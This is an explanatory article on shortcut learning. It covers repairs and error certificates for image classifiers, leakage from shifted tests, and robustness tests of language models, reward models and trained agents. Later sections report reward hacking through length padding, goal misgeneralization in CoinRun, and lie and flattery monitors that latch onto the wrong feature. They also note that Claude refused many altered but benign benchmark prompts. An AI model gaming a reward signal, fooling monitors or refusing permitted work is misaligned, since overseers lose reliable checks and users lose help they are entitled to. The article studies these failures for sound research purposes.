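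The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet's training set carry a watermark, and a ResNet-50 learned to associate the two. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered its accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent and made it label more of them as cartons. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on restyled pictures to reduce the model's reliance on texture. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before the retraining and by 36 points after it. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

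### Why repairing one shortcut can expose another

Alavi explains the effect with a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the features are independent of each other within each class. If a feature agrees with the label in a share u of the training examples, logistic regression with unlimited data gives it the weight

log(u / (1 − u))

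A feature that agrees with the label half the time carries no information and gets a weight of zero. The classifier is right if the features that point to the correct label have more total weight than those that point to the other label.

Suppose the relevant feature agrees with the label 85 per cent of the time, the background 90 per cent and a watermark 80 per cent. Their weights are 1.73, 2.20 and 1.39. A repair randomises a shortcut's value in every training example, which reduces its weight to zero. The table shows the sum for inputs whose relevant feature points to the correct label. A negative sum means a wrong answer.

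| Shortcuts reversed in the input | No repair | Watermark repaired | Background repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.32 | 3.93 | 3.12 | 1.73 |
| Background only | 0.92 | −0.46 | 3.12 | 1.73 |
| Watermark only | 2.55 | 3.93 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
| Both | −1.85 | −0.46 | 0.35 | 1.73 |

When only the background is reversed, the unrepaired classifier is right because the watermark helps to outweigh the background (1.73 − 2.20 + 1.39 = 0.92). Repairing the watermark removes the 1.39, and the sum falls to −0.46. When both the background and the watermark are reversed, the same repair raises the sum from −1.85 to −0.46 because it removes a watermark term of −1.39.

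The sum is lowest when every unrepaired shortcut is reversed. This minimum equals the relevant feature's weight minus the weights of those shortcuts, so repairing another shortcut can only raise it. Worst-case accuracy therefore never falls in this model, although accuracy in a single group can. If the newly repaired shortcut was helping a group, the repair lowers that group's sum by the shortcut's weight, and the group begins to fail if its sum was positive but no larger than that weight.

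The order of repairs also matters. Repairing the background alone makes every sum positive, because the relevant feature's weight of 1.73 exceeds the watermark's 1.39. A developer who can make only one repair should usually fix the strongest shortcut.

These results hold only if the developer edits every training example. If the developer randomises the background in only half of them, the background still agrees with the label 70 per cent of the time and keeps a weight of about 0.85. In Alavi's experiment with cats, dogs and four artificial shortcuts, worst-group accuracy fell from 70.9 to 40.3 per cent when each picture had only a 50 per cent chance of being edited.

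Alavi used the same pictures to test the theory on a deep network, repairing every possible combination of the four shortcuts. This gave 512 comparisons of a group's accuracy before and after one more repair. Accuracy changed significantly in 371 of them, and 97.6 per cent of those changes were in the predicted direction. The theory wrongly predicted that further repairs would not affect groups whose reversed shortcuts had already been repaired. These groups lost 8.5 points on average, because the remaining shortcuts had been helping the network to classify animals that are hard to recognise in small pictures.

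In a larger version with eight shortcuts, Alavi repaired four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points in groups where only unrepaired shortcuts were reversed. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model to ignore several shortcuts will teach it to ignore others.

### Repairing one of two shortcuts in bird photographs

Alavi also pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds and added a watermark to some of them. In training, the background matched the type of bird 95 per cent of the time and the watermark 90 per cent. Alavi then tested each of 5,794 birds in all four combinations of background and watermark. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs.

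| Shortcuts in conflict with the bird | Plain training | Background repaired | Watermark repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Background only | 91.9% | 99.5% | 86.2% | 98.6% |
| Watermark only | 97.3% | 93.5% | 99.5% | 98.4% |
| Both | 66.5% | 93.5% | 85.8% | 98.3% |

Repairing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points where only the watermark conflicted. Repairing both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 per cent. Alavi found the same pattern with a CLIP network.

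An ordinary test, with the same mix of pictures as the training data, would have shown almost none of this. Both shortcuts conflict with the bird in only 0.5 per cent of those pictures, so the background repair changes overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

Removing one shortcut does not necessarily make a network rely more on another. In the simple model, the background's weight is 2.20 both before and after the watermark repair. In the photographs, the repair increased the average effect of changing the background on the network's raw scores from 4.4 to 5.0. But the effect of changing the bird rose from 9.3 to 11.2, so the background mattered slightly less relative to the bird. The fall from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent is therefore better explained by the loss of the watermark's help than by greater reliance on the background. Group accuracies alone can't distinguish these explanations, so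 a developer has to edit the remaining shortcut and measure the response.

The theory predicts the direction of these changes much better than their size. If Alavi puts the photographs' average weights into the formula, every sum is positive, so no group should fail. The errors come from individual birds that are harder to recognise than average.

### Edits that change the right answer

A repair can also weaken the relevant feature. If an editor accidentally replaces a land bird with a water bird but keeps the label "land bird", the network learns that the bird's appearance does not reliably predict the label. Such faulty edits, at a rate of 5 per cent, eliminated the whole gain from Alavi's background repair.

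The formula for the weights shows how so few faulty edits can do so much damage. In the three-feature example, suppose the developer has repaired the background but not the watermark. The relevant feature agrees with the label 85 per cent of the time and the watermark 80 per cent. A share δ of faulty edits lowers the relevant feature's agreement to

0.85(1 − δ) + 0.15δ

This falls to 80 per cent when δ reaches 0.05/0.70, or 7.1 per cent. Above that, the watermark outweighs the relevant feature, and the classifier fails whenever the two conflict. If the developer has repaired both shortcuts, the limit on δ is 50 per cent, because nothing competes with the relevant feature. Faulty edits are therefore more dangerous when the repair is partial.

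Unequal class sizes lower the limit, since the classifier already favours the more common class. For the bird photographs, Alavi first predicted limits of 10 per cent with only the background repaired and 50 per cent with both repaired. Only 21 per cent of the birds were water birds, and correcting for this lowered the limits to about 3 and 21 per cent. The corrected limits match the results well, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the original predictions fail.

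Worst-group accuracy can hide this kind of damage. With both shortcuts repaired and 20 per cent of the edits faulty, the network classified every bird as a land bird. It still scored 78.9 per cent in the worst group, because Alavi's groups combined both types of bird and 78.9 per cent of the birds were land birds. Splitting each group by the correct label would have shown zero accuracy on water birds.

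Fitting the training data perfectly can make faulty edits more harmful. Alavi simulated 1,000 examples, one of which was a faulty edit. The unrepaired shortcuts agreed with the label in every example. After 873 training steps, the classifier fitted the faulty example by relying on the shortcuts, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. A strong enough penalty on large weights prevented this.

The audit of accepted edits described earlier guards against this. Without it, edits that swapped the bird entered Alavi's training data, and worst-group accuracy was 85.6 per cent instead of 98.2. The audit's sample must be large enough for the repair, though. Finding no faults in 50 edits shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the fault rate is below 5.8 per cent, and the limit for the partial repair of the bird photographs is 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below that limit with the same confidence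 would take 99 edits without a fault.

### Turning the audit into an error bound

Alavi also uses the audit to calculate an upper limit on a repaired model's error rate, called a certificate. The idea is simple: if an edit preserves the correct answer, the model can be wrong on the edited copy only if it was wrong on the original or if the edit changed its prediction. With high probability, the error rate on validly edited inputs is therefore at most

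e + ε₁ + (c + ε₂) / (1 − d)

Here e is the measured error rate on ordinary inputs, c is the share of accepted edits that changed the prediction, and d is the audit's upper limit on the share of faulty edits. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ allow for sampling error. Dividing by 1 − d covers the possibility that every changed prediction came from a valid edit. If there are several kinds of edit, the developer uses the one that gives the largest last term.

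For the bird photographs, Alavi used 2,897 test birds, which makes ε₁ 2.7 points and ε₂ 2.9 points. An audit of 50 edits found no faults, which gave a d of 9.1 per cent. This is higher than the usual 5.8 because several limits have to hold at once. If e were 1.5 per cent and c were 1 per cent, the bound would be 1.5 + 2.7 + (1 + 2.9)/0.909, or about 8.5 per cent. The actual bounds for the fully repaired network were 7.8 to 8.9 per cent, while the measured error rates were only 1.6 to 1.8 per cent.

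The certificate covers much less than a developer might hope:

- It covers only the kinds of edit the developer tried, so it is no protection against an undiscovered shortcut.
- It covers one edit at a time. In one simulation, two edits changed 24.0 and 19.5 per cent of predictions when applied separately, but the model got every input wrong when both were applied.
- It doesn't bound the error rate on conflicting cases directly. A randomly chosen background conflicts with the bird only half the time, so a bound of 8 per cent allows an error rate of up to 16 per cent when it does conflict.
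- It assumes that the program that accepts edits doesn't favour harmless ones. When Alavi made this program reject 90 per cent of the valid edits that changed a prediction, the bound failed in 98 per cent of trials.

The developer also has to calculate the bound from inputs and audited edits that they did not use to find the shortcuts or train the model. The same applies to shifted tests.

### When a shifted test stops being a test

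A shifted test estimates how a model will cope with a change its developer did not prepare for, but only if the developer has not used it to choose settings. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found a clear case of this problem in VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images. Its builders rearranged an older dataset so that answers common in training for a given type of question are rare in the test. For example, if most training questions that begin "Is there a" are answered "yes", most such test questions may be answered "no".

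The dataset had no official validation set, so many researchers chose their settings using the test set. Many methods also exploited the fact that the test reversed how often answers appeared in training. Teney, Kafle and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a program that ignored the image and guessed at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It answered 83 per cent of yes-or-no questions in the shifted test correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the best published method in their comparison.

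They also trained a real model with a penalty that discouraged it from answering without using the image. The table shows how the strength of the penalty affected accuracy. Open-ended questions are those whose answer is not "yes", "no" or a number.

| Strength of penalty | Ordinary test | Shifted test, all questions | Shifted test, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 38.8% | 44.0% |
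| 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 46.0% |
| 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 44.2% |

A researcher who tuned the penalty on the whole shifted test would choose a strength of 12. Compared with a strength of 5, this lowers accuracy on the ordinary test and on open-ended questions, which are much harder to answer by exploiting the reversal. Researchers had often missed this drop on the ordinary test because they measured ordinary accuracy on a second copy of the model, retrained on the older dataset, which has more balanced answers. Measured that way, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points instead of 10.5.

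A shifted test can stop being a fair check even if the developer never trains on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as a leak when a developer chooses settings after looking at the shifted inputs, or chooses them to improve a published score. Debugging also leaks information from the test, because the developer reads its errors to identify the shortcut and design a repair. The developer therefore needs new data to check the repair.

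Chance can also make the best repair look better than it is. If a developer compares 20 repaired models, each with a true accuracy of 85 per cent, on 200 examples, and their errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 4.7 points too high on average. The exaggeration is smaller if the models make similar mistakes or the test is larger. But a larger test doesn't help if the chosen settings rely on the way its builders created the shift.

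*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several new domains, such as several hospitals, because it is harder to tune a model to all of them at once. It also suggests measuring how much information leaks from the shifted test set into model selection by choosing one model on ordinary validation data and another on the shifted test set, then comparing their accuracy on the shifted test set.

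### A protocol for rechecking

The final check should compare the original and repaired models on the same inputs, with all settings fixed beforehand:

1. Use shifted data that nobody has looked at or used for tuning, with several kinds and sizes of shift. If the repair used edited pictures, include real ones or use a different editor, since the model may have learned to ignore only the first editor's changes.
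2. Measure accuracy for every combination of reversed shortcuts, separately for each correct label.
3. Search the repaired model for shortcuts again, including suspects that the original model ignored, and compare each edit with a placebo edit.
4. Measure ordinary accuracy on the same trained model, without retraining it.
5. Repeat the training from several random starting points, and report the spread and the worst run as well as the average.

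The number of groups grows quickly as shortcuts are added. Four two-valued shortcuts and two labels make 32 groups, or 3,200 pictures at 100 per group. If that is too many, a sensible minimum is to reverse each shortcut alone and then all of them together. Single reversals can reveal groups that have lost a helpful shortcut, and reversing everything tests the worst case. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend also testing on the large subsets where more accurate models do worse, which can help when nobody has named the shortcuts.

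Searching again after a repair is worthwhile because the network can start to use a feature it previously ignored. In one of Alavi's runs with cats and dogs, changing a faint striped pattern moved the original network's score margin by only 0.08. After Alavi repaired the other three shortcuts, the same change moved it by 2.97. A list of suspected features based only on the original network would have left out the pattern.

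A fall in ordinary accuracy can be harder to interpret, because it may follow from either a harmful repair or a successful one. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that penalties meant to suppress shortcuts can suppress relevant features too. But a successful repair may also lower ordinary accuracy, because the model no longer uses the shortcut to get easy answers. Testing on equal numbers of every combination helps distinguish the two cases. When Alavi repaired all four shortcuts in the cat and dog pictures, ordinary accuracy fell from 99 to 73 per cent, but average accuracy over the 16 combinations rose from 51 to 72 per cent. If both had fallen, damage to the relevant feature would have been the more likely explanation.

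Comparing the original and repaired models picture by picture makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose a repair corrects the model's answers on 5 of a group's 400 pictures but introduces errors on 25 others. Accuracy falls by 5 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Testing the two models on separate samples of 400 pictures would give a standard error of about 2.5 points if their accuracy were near 85 per cent.

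Repeated training matters because the results of some repairs vary widely between runs. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on the cats and dogs ranged from 0.8 to 50.1 per cent over five runs, so a single run could have made it look useless or fairly effective.

If the check finds a group on which the model now performs worse, the developer can extend the repair to the shortcut responsible and test again on new data. If that isn't possible, whether to keep the repair depends on where the model will be used. The background repair in the bird photographs would help in a collection where both shortcuts often conflict with the bird, but would do harm where only the watermark conflicts with it.

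## Language models, reward models and trained agents

Hu and colleagues could reverse the link between hair colour and gender because they had chosen the training photographs. Testers can rarely do the same with a language model. The training text is vast and often secret, so people outside the company that trained the model can't tell whether a prompt is out of distribution. The suspected features are also harder to isolate because they concern wording, format or topic. A trained agent, such as one that plays games, can also fail by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

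Even the prompt can change how well a model handles different kinds of cases. Janizek and colleagues describe earlier work in which GPT-4o judged skin lesions about equally well on light and dark skin when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved its performance for patients with darker skin and worsened it for patients with lighter skin.

Testers often compare a model's answers to a prompt and to a counterfactual edit of that prompt. The edit breaks the association between feature and answer. Testers don't need access to the training data, because the comparison shows the model's current behavior, regardless of where the model learned it. The comparison doesn't show how often the problem will arise in use, so testers still need a sample of real prompts to estimate that.

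### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

In one math word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

The example comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues added irrelevant statements like this to grade-school problems. All the models tested became less accurate, and the accuracy of one small model, Phi-3-mini, fell by over 65 per cent. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement often didn't help, although it helped some weaker models a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning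 formally.

The accuracy drop alone doesn't establish this. A reader might reasonably take the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave them out, and any added sentence makes a problem longer, which could itself lower accuracy. To help separate the effect of length, Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math*, compared each distracting clause with a neutral one of the same length that contained the same numbers. They had to write their own distracting clauses because the 2024 set was never released, so later results don't come from the same questions.

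Another part of the 2024 study changed only the names and numbers in the problems, and a repetition gave mixed results. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from 50.0 to 25.6 per cent, but *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found a fall from 48.0 to only 47.7 per cent. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 20 points in the repetition, compared with 12 in the original study.

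Newer models differ widely in how well they ignore irrelevant sentences. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) changed the same 100 problems in several ways and at graded strengths. The scores for changed problems in this table weight larger changes more heavily.

| Model | Unchanged problems | Irrelevant sentences added | Conflicting instructions added |
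|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% | 56.1% |

Only GPT-4o mini did much worse when given irrelevant sentences. Phi-4-mini was less accurate overall but no more affected by them, so overall accuracy predicts this weakness poorly.

Results for stronger models support the same conclusion. *QMFOL* (2026) adds up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy than most other models, and a control for text length showed that the rules themselves, rather than the extra length, caused most of the decline. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) alters the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. The leading models mostly coped, though Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Models with downloadable weights lost up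 to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than those tested, so irrelevant sentences are probably now a problem mainly for smaller or older models.

Golsefid also changed some problems in a way that should alter the answer, by giving them an impossible premise that the model should point out. The three commercial models pointed this out only 7 to 8 per cent of the time and otherwise mostly carried on with the arithmetic. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, pointed it out 47 per cent of the time.

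### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A language model may also learn that sentences with a certain grammatical pattern are usually about a certain subject. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example "Where is Paris located?", whose answer is France. A model that relies on the pattern may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense.

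To test this under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo 2 models, whose original training data are public, on 21,606 statements of fact. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts, using either the usual sentence pattern or one from another type of fact. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model completed the fact correctly.

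| Wording | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The pattern changed the model's answers, so the model had not simply memorised which names go together. It also gave the trained answer as often with antonyms as with synonyms, so its answers depended little on what the sentence said about the two names.

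However, accuracy fell to 13 per cent on random words that kept the grammatical pattern, which weakens the claim that grammar alone was responsible. The model seems to have needed a recognisable sentence as well as a familiar sequence of parts of speech.

The evidence on finished models is weaker still. Shaib and colleagues tested several models on judging whether short messages are positive or negative. They couldn't see which patterns the commercial models had trained on, so they counted a pattern as familiar for a given example if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. After they replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69 per cent on familiar patterns and 36 per cent on unfamiliar ones, and OLMo 2 7B scored 85 and 48 per cent.

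Part of that gap comes from how the prompts were sorted. Prompts that a model got wrong tend to be harder for it, so it would probably do worse on reworded versions even without such a shortcut. Sorting by training records avoids this problem, but only works for models whose records are public. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o result speculative because they couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the relevant data.

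### Reward models

Companies often train a language model with a second model, called a *reward model*, that scores its answers. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If r is the score, its training loss on a pair is

−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Any feature that helps to predict people's choices lowers this loss, including length.

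A small bias in a reward model can matter more than the same bias in an ordinary classifier, because a language model trained on the reward model's scores learns to exploit it. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for every 100 words. This hardly affects the comparison between two answers of similar length, but if the language model learns to add 1,000 words of padding, it gains a full point without improving the answer.

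*UNMASK* applied its search for surface patterns to RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. The patterns differed across the benchmark's six parts. In the part about staying on topic, length and formatting were associated with rejected answers. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. Headings mattered in the factual accuracy part, and a teacher-like opening phrase mattered in the mathematics part. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical filter.

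These are correlations in the benchmark, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses them. They still affect how to interpret a score. If the long answers are usually the wrong ones, a reward model that just gives shorter answers higher scores will do well on the benchmark. A fair test needs pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter.

Refusal is a relevant feature when a request is dangerous, so a reward model should favour it. A tester can check whether the model rewards refusal or only apologetic wording by using a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. The helpful answer should then score higher than the apology.

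Rewriting an answer to change its length usually makes other changes too, such as correcting its spelling. *RATE* (Reber et al., 2024) addresses this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of length, it might have a language model shorten an answer and then lengthen the shortened version. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original. Because both texts have been through the rewriter, its unintended changes largely cancel out, much as they do with a placebo edit.

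Other tests make changes that shouldn't affect the score. In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues altered prompts and answers in ways that preserved their meaning or quality, and some leading reward models then did worse than chance at picking the better answer. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust.

### An agent that ran past the coin

An agent trained by reward can be competent and still have learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent would earn the same reward whether it had learned to reach the coin or the end. When the experimenters later moved the coin, the agents still avoided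 the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way.

The reward alone wouldn't have revealed this, since it also falls when an agent can't cope with new levels. A tester has to record what the agent does instead of collecting the coin. Here are invented results for two agents on 100 levels:

| | Collects the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
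| Agent A | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| Agent B | 40 | 5 | 55 |

Both earn the same reward, but A has probably learned the wrong goal and B lacks skill. The 40 coins that A collects don't show that collecting coins is part of its goal, because some will lie in its path. Placing the coin where the agent has to make a detour to reach it gives a clearer result.

Langosco and colleagues also varied the coin's position in a small share of the training levels, so running to the end of those levels no longer guaranteed a reward. Agents trained this way ignored the coin much less often, even when the share was only a few per cent.

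It isn't always obvious which goal is wrong. In another of their experiments, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they tended to go to the gem. Nothing in their training determined whether colour or shape was the goal, which is the same ambiguity that Lin and colleagues proved for labelled data.

### Predicting which feature a classifier learns

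Companies also use classifiers to monitor what language models write, for example to detect lies or flattery. Their training data can be ambiguous in the same way. If all the code in the training examples is in Spanish and all the ordinary prose is in English, a classifier can learn to detect either code or Spanish.

Researchers set up 1,326 contests of this kind between 37 features of text, using the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. After training, they tested each classifier on text that broke the pairing, such as English code and Spanish prose, to see which feature it relied on. They compared the *fine-tuned* language model, with all its weights adjusted for the task, to a *probe*, a simple linear classifier trained on the internal activations of the unchanged model.

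They found they could give each feature a single number, its *strength*, like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts how much the classifier favours the stronger feature, in log odds. For example, strengths of 5 and 2 differ by 3, which means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the first feature. When they left out one pair of features and predicted its result from the other pairs, they correctly predicted which feature the classifier favoured 92 per cent of the time for fine-tuned models and 97 per cent for probes.

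Lying and flattery were among the weakest features, while the language of the text was among the strongest. A lie detector could therefore easily learn another feature that correlates with lying in its training data, such as the method used to produce the examples. Telling the classifier in the prompt which feature to judge usually helped the fine-tuned model but barely affected the probe. If a developer can't remove the correlation from the training data, fine-tuning with a clear instruction looks like a better choice than a probe.

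The ratings don't fully explain which feature wins, because reversing the pairing in the training data changed the winner for some pairs of features. The researchers relied heavily on AI to write the code and did not review it in detail, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the rank of any one feature.

### Removing features inside the model

A developer who can inspect a model's internals has another way to use human judgement about which features are irrelevant. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied heavily on gender.

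The researchers first used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then traced which features influenced the classifier's answer. A person looked at the text that activated each of these features and judged whether the feature concerned profession or gender, and the researchers switched off the gender ones. They called this method SHIFT, but it is unrelated to the 2025 framework of the same name for explaining falls in accuracy. After some retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, even though gender and profession were perfectly linked in its own training data. The person's judgement supplied the information missing from that data, so the method depends on features that people can recognise.

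In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) prevent a model from learning a shortcut. They find directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts and remove them throughout fine-tuning, so training can't reward the model for using them. After fine-tuning, the model runs with nothing removed. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and the method reduced such answers about tenfold.

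Removing a component is a bad repair if the model also relies on it for the task. Qu and Gomes found this in the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. They took problems that the model solved with a neutral clause but not with a distracting one, and copied its internal state from the neutral version into its processing of the distracting version. Copying the state at layers up to 22 restored the model's confidence in the right answer almost completely, but by layer 36 it had little effect. They conclude that the distraction interferes between these layers, where the model plans which operations to use.

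They then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a component that carries information from one part of the text to another. They found the step where the model starts to use the irrelevant clause and scored each head by how strongly its attention to the clause pushed the model towards that step. Of the heads in this band of layers, 163 pushed towards it and 134 pushed against it. The table shows what happened when they doubled each group's output on problems the model had got wrong, and when they switched the group off on problems it had got right.

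| Attention heads | Failed problems solved after doubling | Solved problems still right after switching off |
|---|---|---|
| 134 that push against using the clause | 51% | 47% |
| 163 that push towards using it | 33% | 6% |
| Both groups | 45% | 2% |
| Similar number of random heads elsewhere | 19% | 98% |

With random heads, the model solved 19 per cent of the problems it had failed, so the choice of heads accounts for about 32 of the 51 percentage points. The heads that pushed the model towards the distracting clause were also essential for planning the solution, since switching them off made it fail 94 per cent of the problems it could normally solve. Qu and Gomes present the doubling as evidence of where to make a repair, and leave the repair to future work.

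A developer can also leave the shortcut out of the model's context. When a model reasons step by step, its context normally includes everything it has written so far. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, point out that an earlier result may happen to equal the final answer in the training examples, so the model can learn to copy it. They have the model solve each part of a problem in a separate context and pass back only the answer. Given enough data, both approaches did well on problems like those in training. On somewhat longer problems, step-by-step reasoning in a single context failed, but using separate contexts still worked. This method only helps if each part can be solved without the text left out of its context.

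### Averaging over edits without retraining

Many people who use a language model can't retrain it or look inside it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, offer them a repair that changes only how they query the model. Suppose a model grades solutions to mathematics problems and tends to agree with any opinion the user gives. For each solution, the user makes one copy for every possible opinion, asks the model about each copy, and averages the answers:

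f(x) = Σ_s w_s · M(x with the shortcut set to s)

Here M is the model's probability that the solution is correct, and the weights w_s add up to one. The user's original opinion no longer affects the result, as long as the edits change nothing else and the weights don't depend on that opinion.

The ideal weight for an opinion is how often it accompanied this kind of solution in the training data. Matton and colleagues show that the ideal weights generally can't be found from the model and unlabelled test data alone. An invented example with two possible training sets shows why. In both sets, every comment either approves or disapproves of the solution.

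| | Training set A | Training set B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions with an approving comment | 95% | 99.7% |
| Wrong solutions with an approving comment | 5% | 50% |
| Model's probability with an approving comment | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Model's probability with a disapproving comment | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Ideal weight for the approving copy | 77% | 98.5% |
| Best estimate without the comment | 80% | 97.4% |

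The model gives the same two answers in both cases, but the best estimate differs by 17 points. The gap between the answers measures how much the two comments differ in their effect on the model, but not how much of that difference is due to approval and how much to disapproval. Unlabelled test data don't separate the two effects if comments and correctness are unrelated in those data.

A simple alternative is to weight the copies equally. Under the assumptions of Matton and colleagues, this ranks the solutions in the same order as the ideal weights, so the AUC is the same, but the probabilities may be wrong. In the example, equal weights give 58 per cent in both cases. Another option is to weight each copy by the probability the model assigns to its text. This gives the ideal weights if the model has learned the training distribution accurately and the edits are equally natural.

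They tested both options on six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was grading mathematics solutions, with the user's opinion as the shortcut. The other was distinguishing attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. They fine-tuned the models on data with a strong shortcut and reversed it in the test data. Some models learned to predict the whole text and others only the label. The table gives the average AUC.

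| Method | Mathematics, whole text | Mathematics, label only | Occupation, whole text | Occupation, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Weights from text probabilities | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data, no averaging | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

Averaging removed most of the harm. Weights based on text probabilities did best when the model had learned to predict the whole text. They were worse than equal weights when it had learned to predict only the label, because its text probabilities then gave little information about the data behind its answers. Matton and colleagues therefore add checks that need no labels, and use equal weights if any check fails.

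The method also helped models that had received no special training. When the user's opinion was usually wrong, these models graded mathematics with an AUC of 0.113, which means they mostly repeated the opinion. Equal weights raised the AUC to 0.609. On the occupation task, where gender influenced these models less, the AUC rose only from 0.762 to 0.792.

Averaging needs one query for each value of the shortcut, and the experimenters must know the shortcut and its values beforehand. The edits were easy for mathematics, where a program could swap one sentence for another. For the biographies, the experimenters used Claude Opus to change the gender, and any trace of the original gender it missed would still influence the average.
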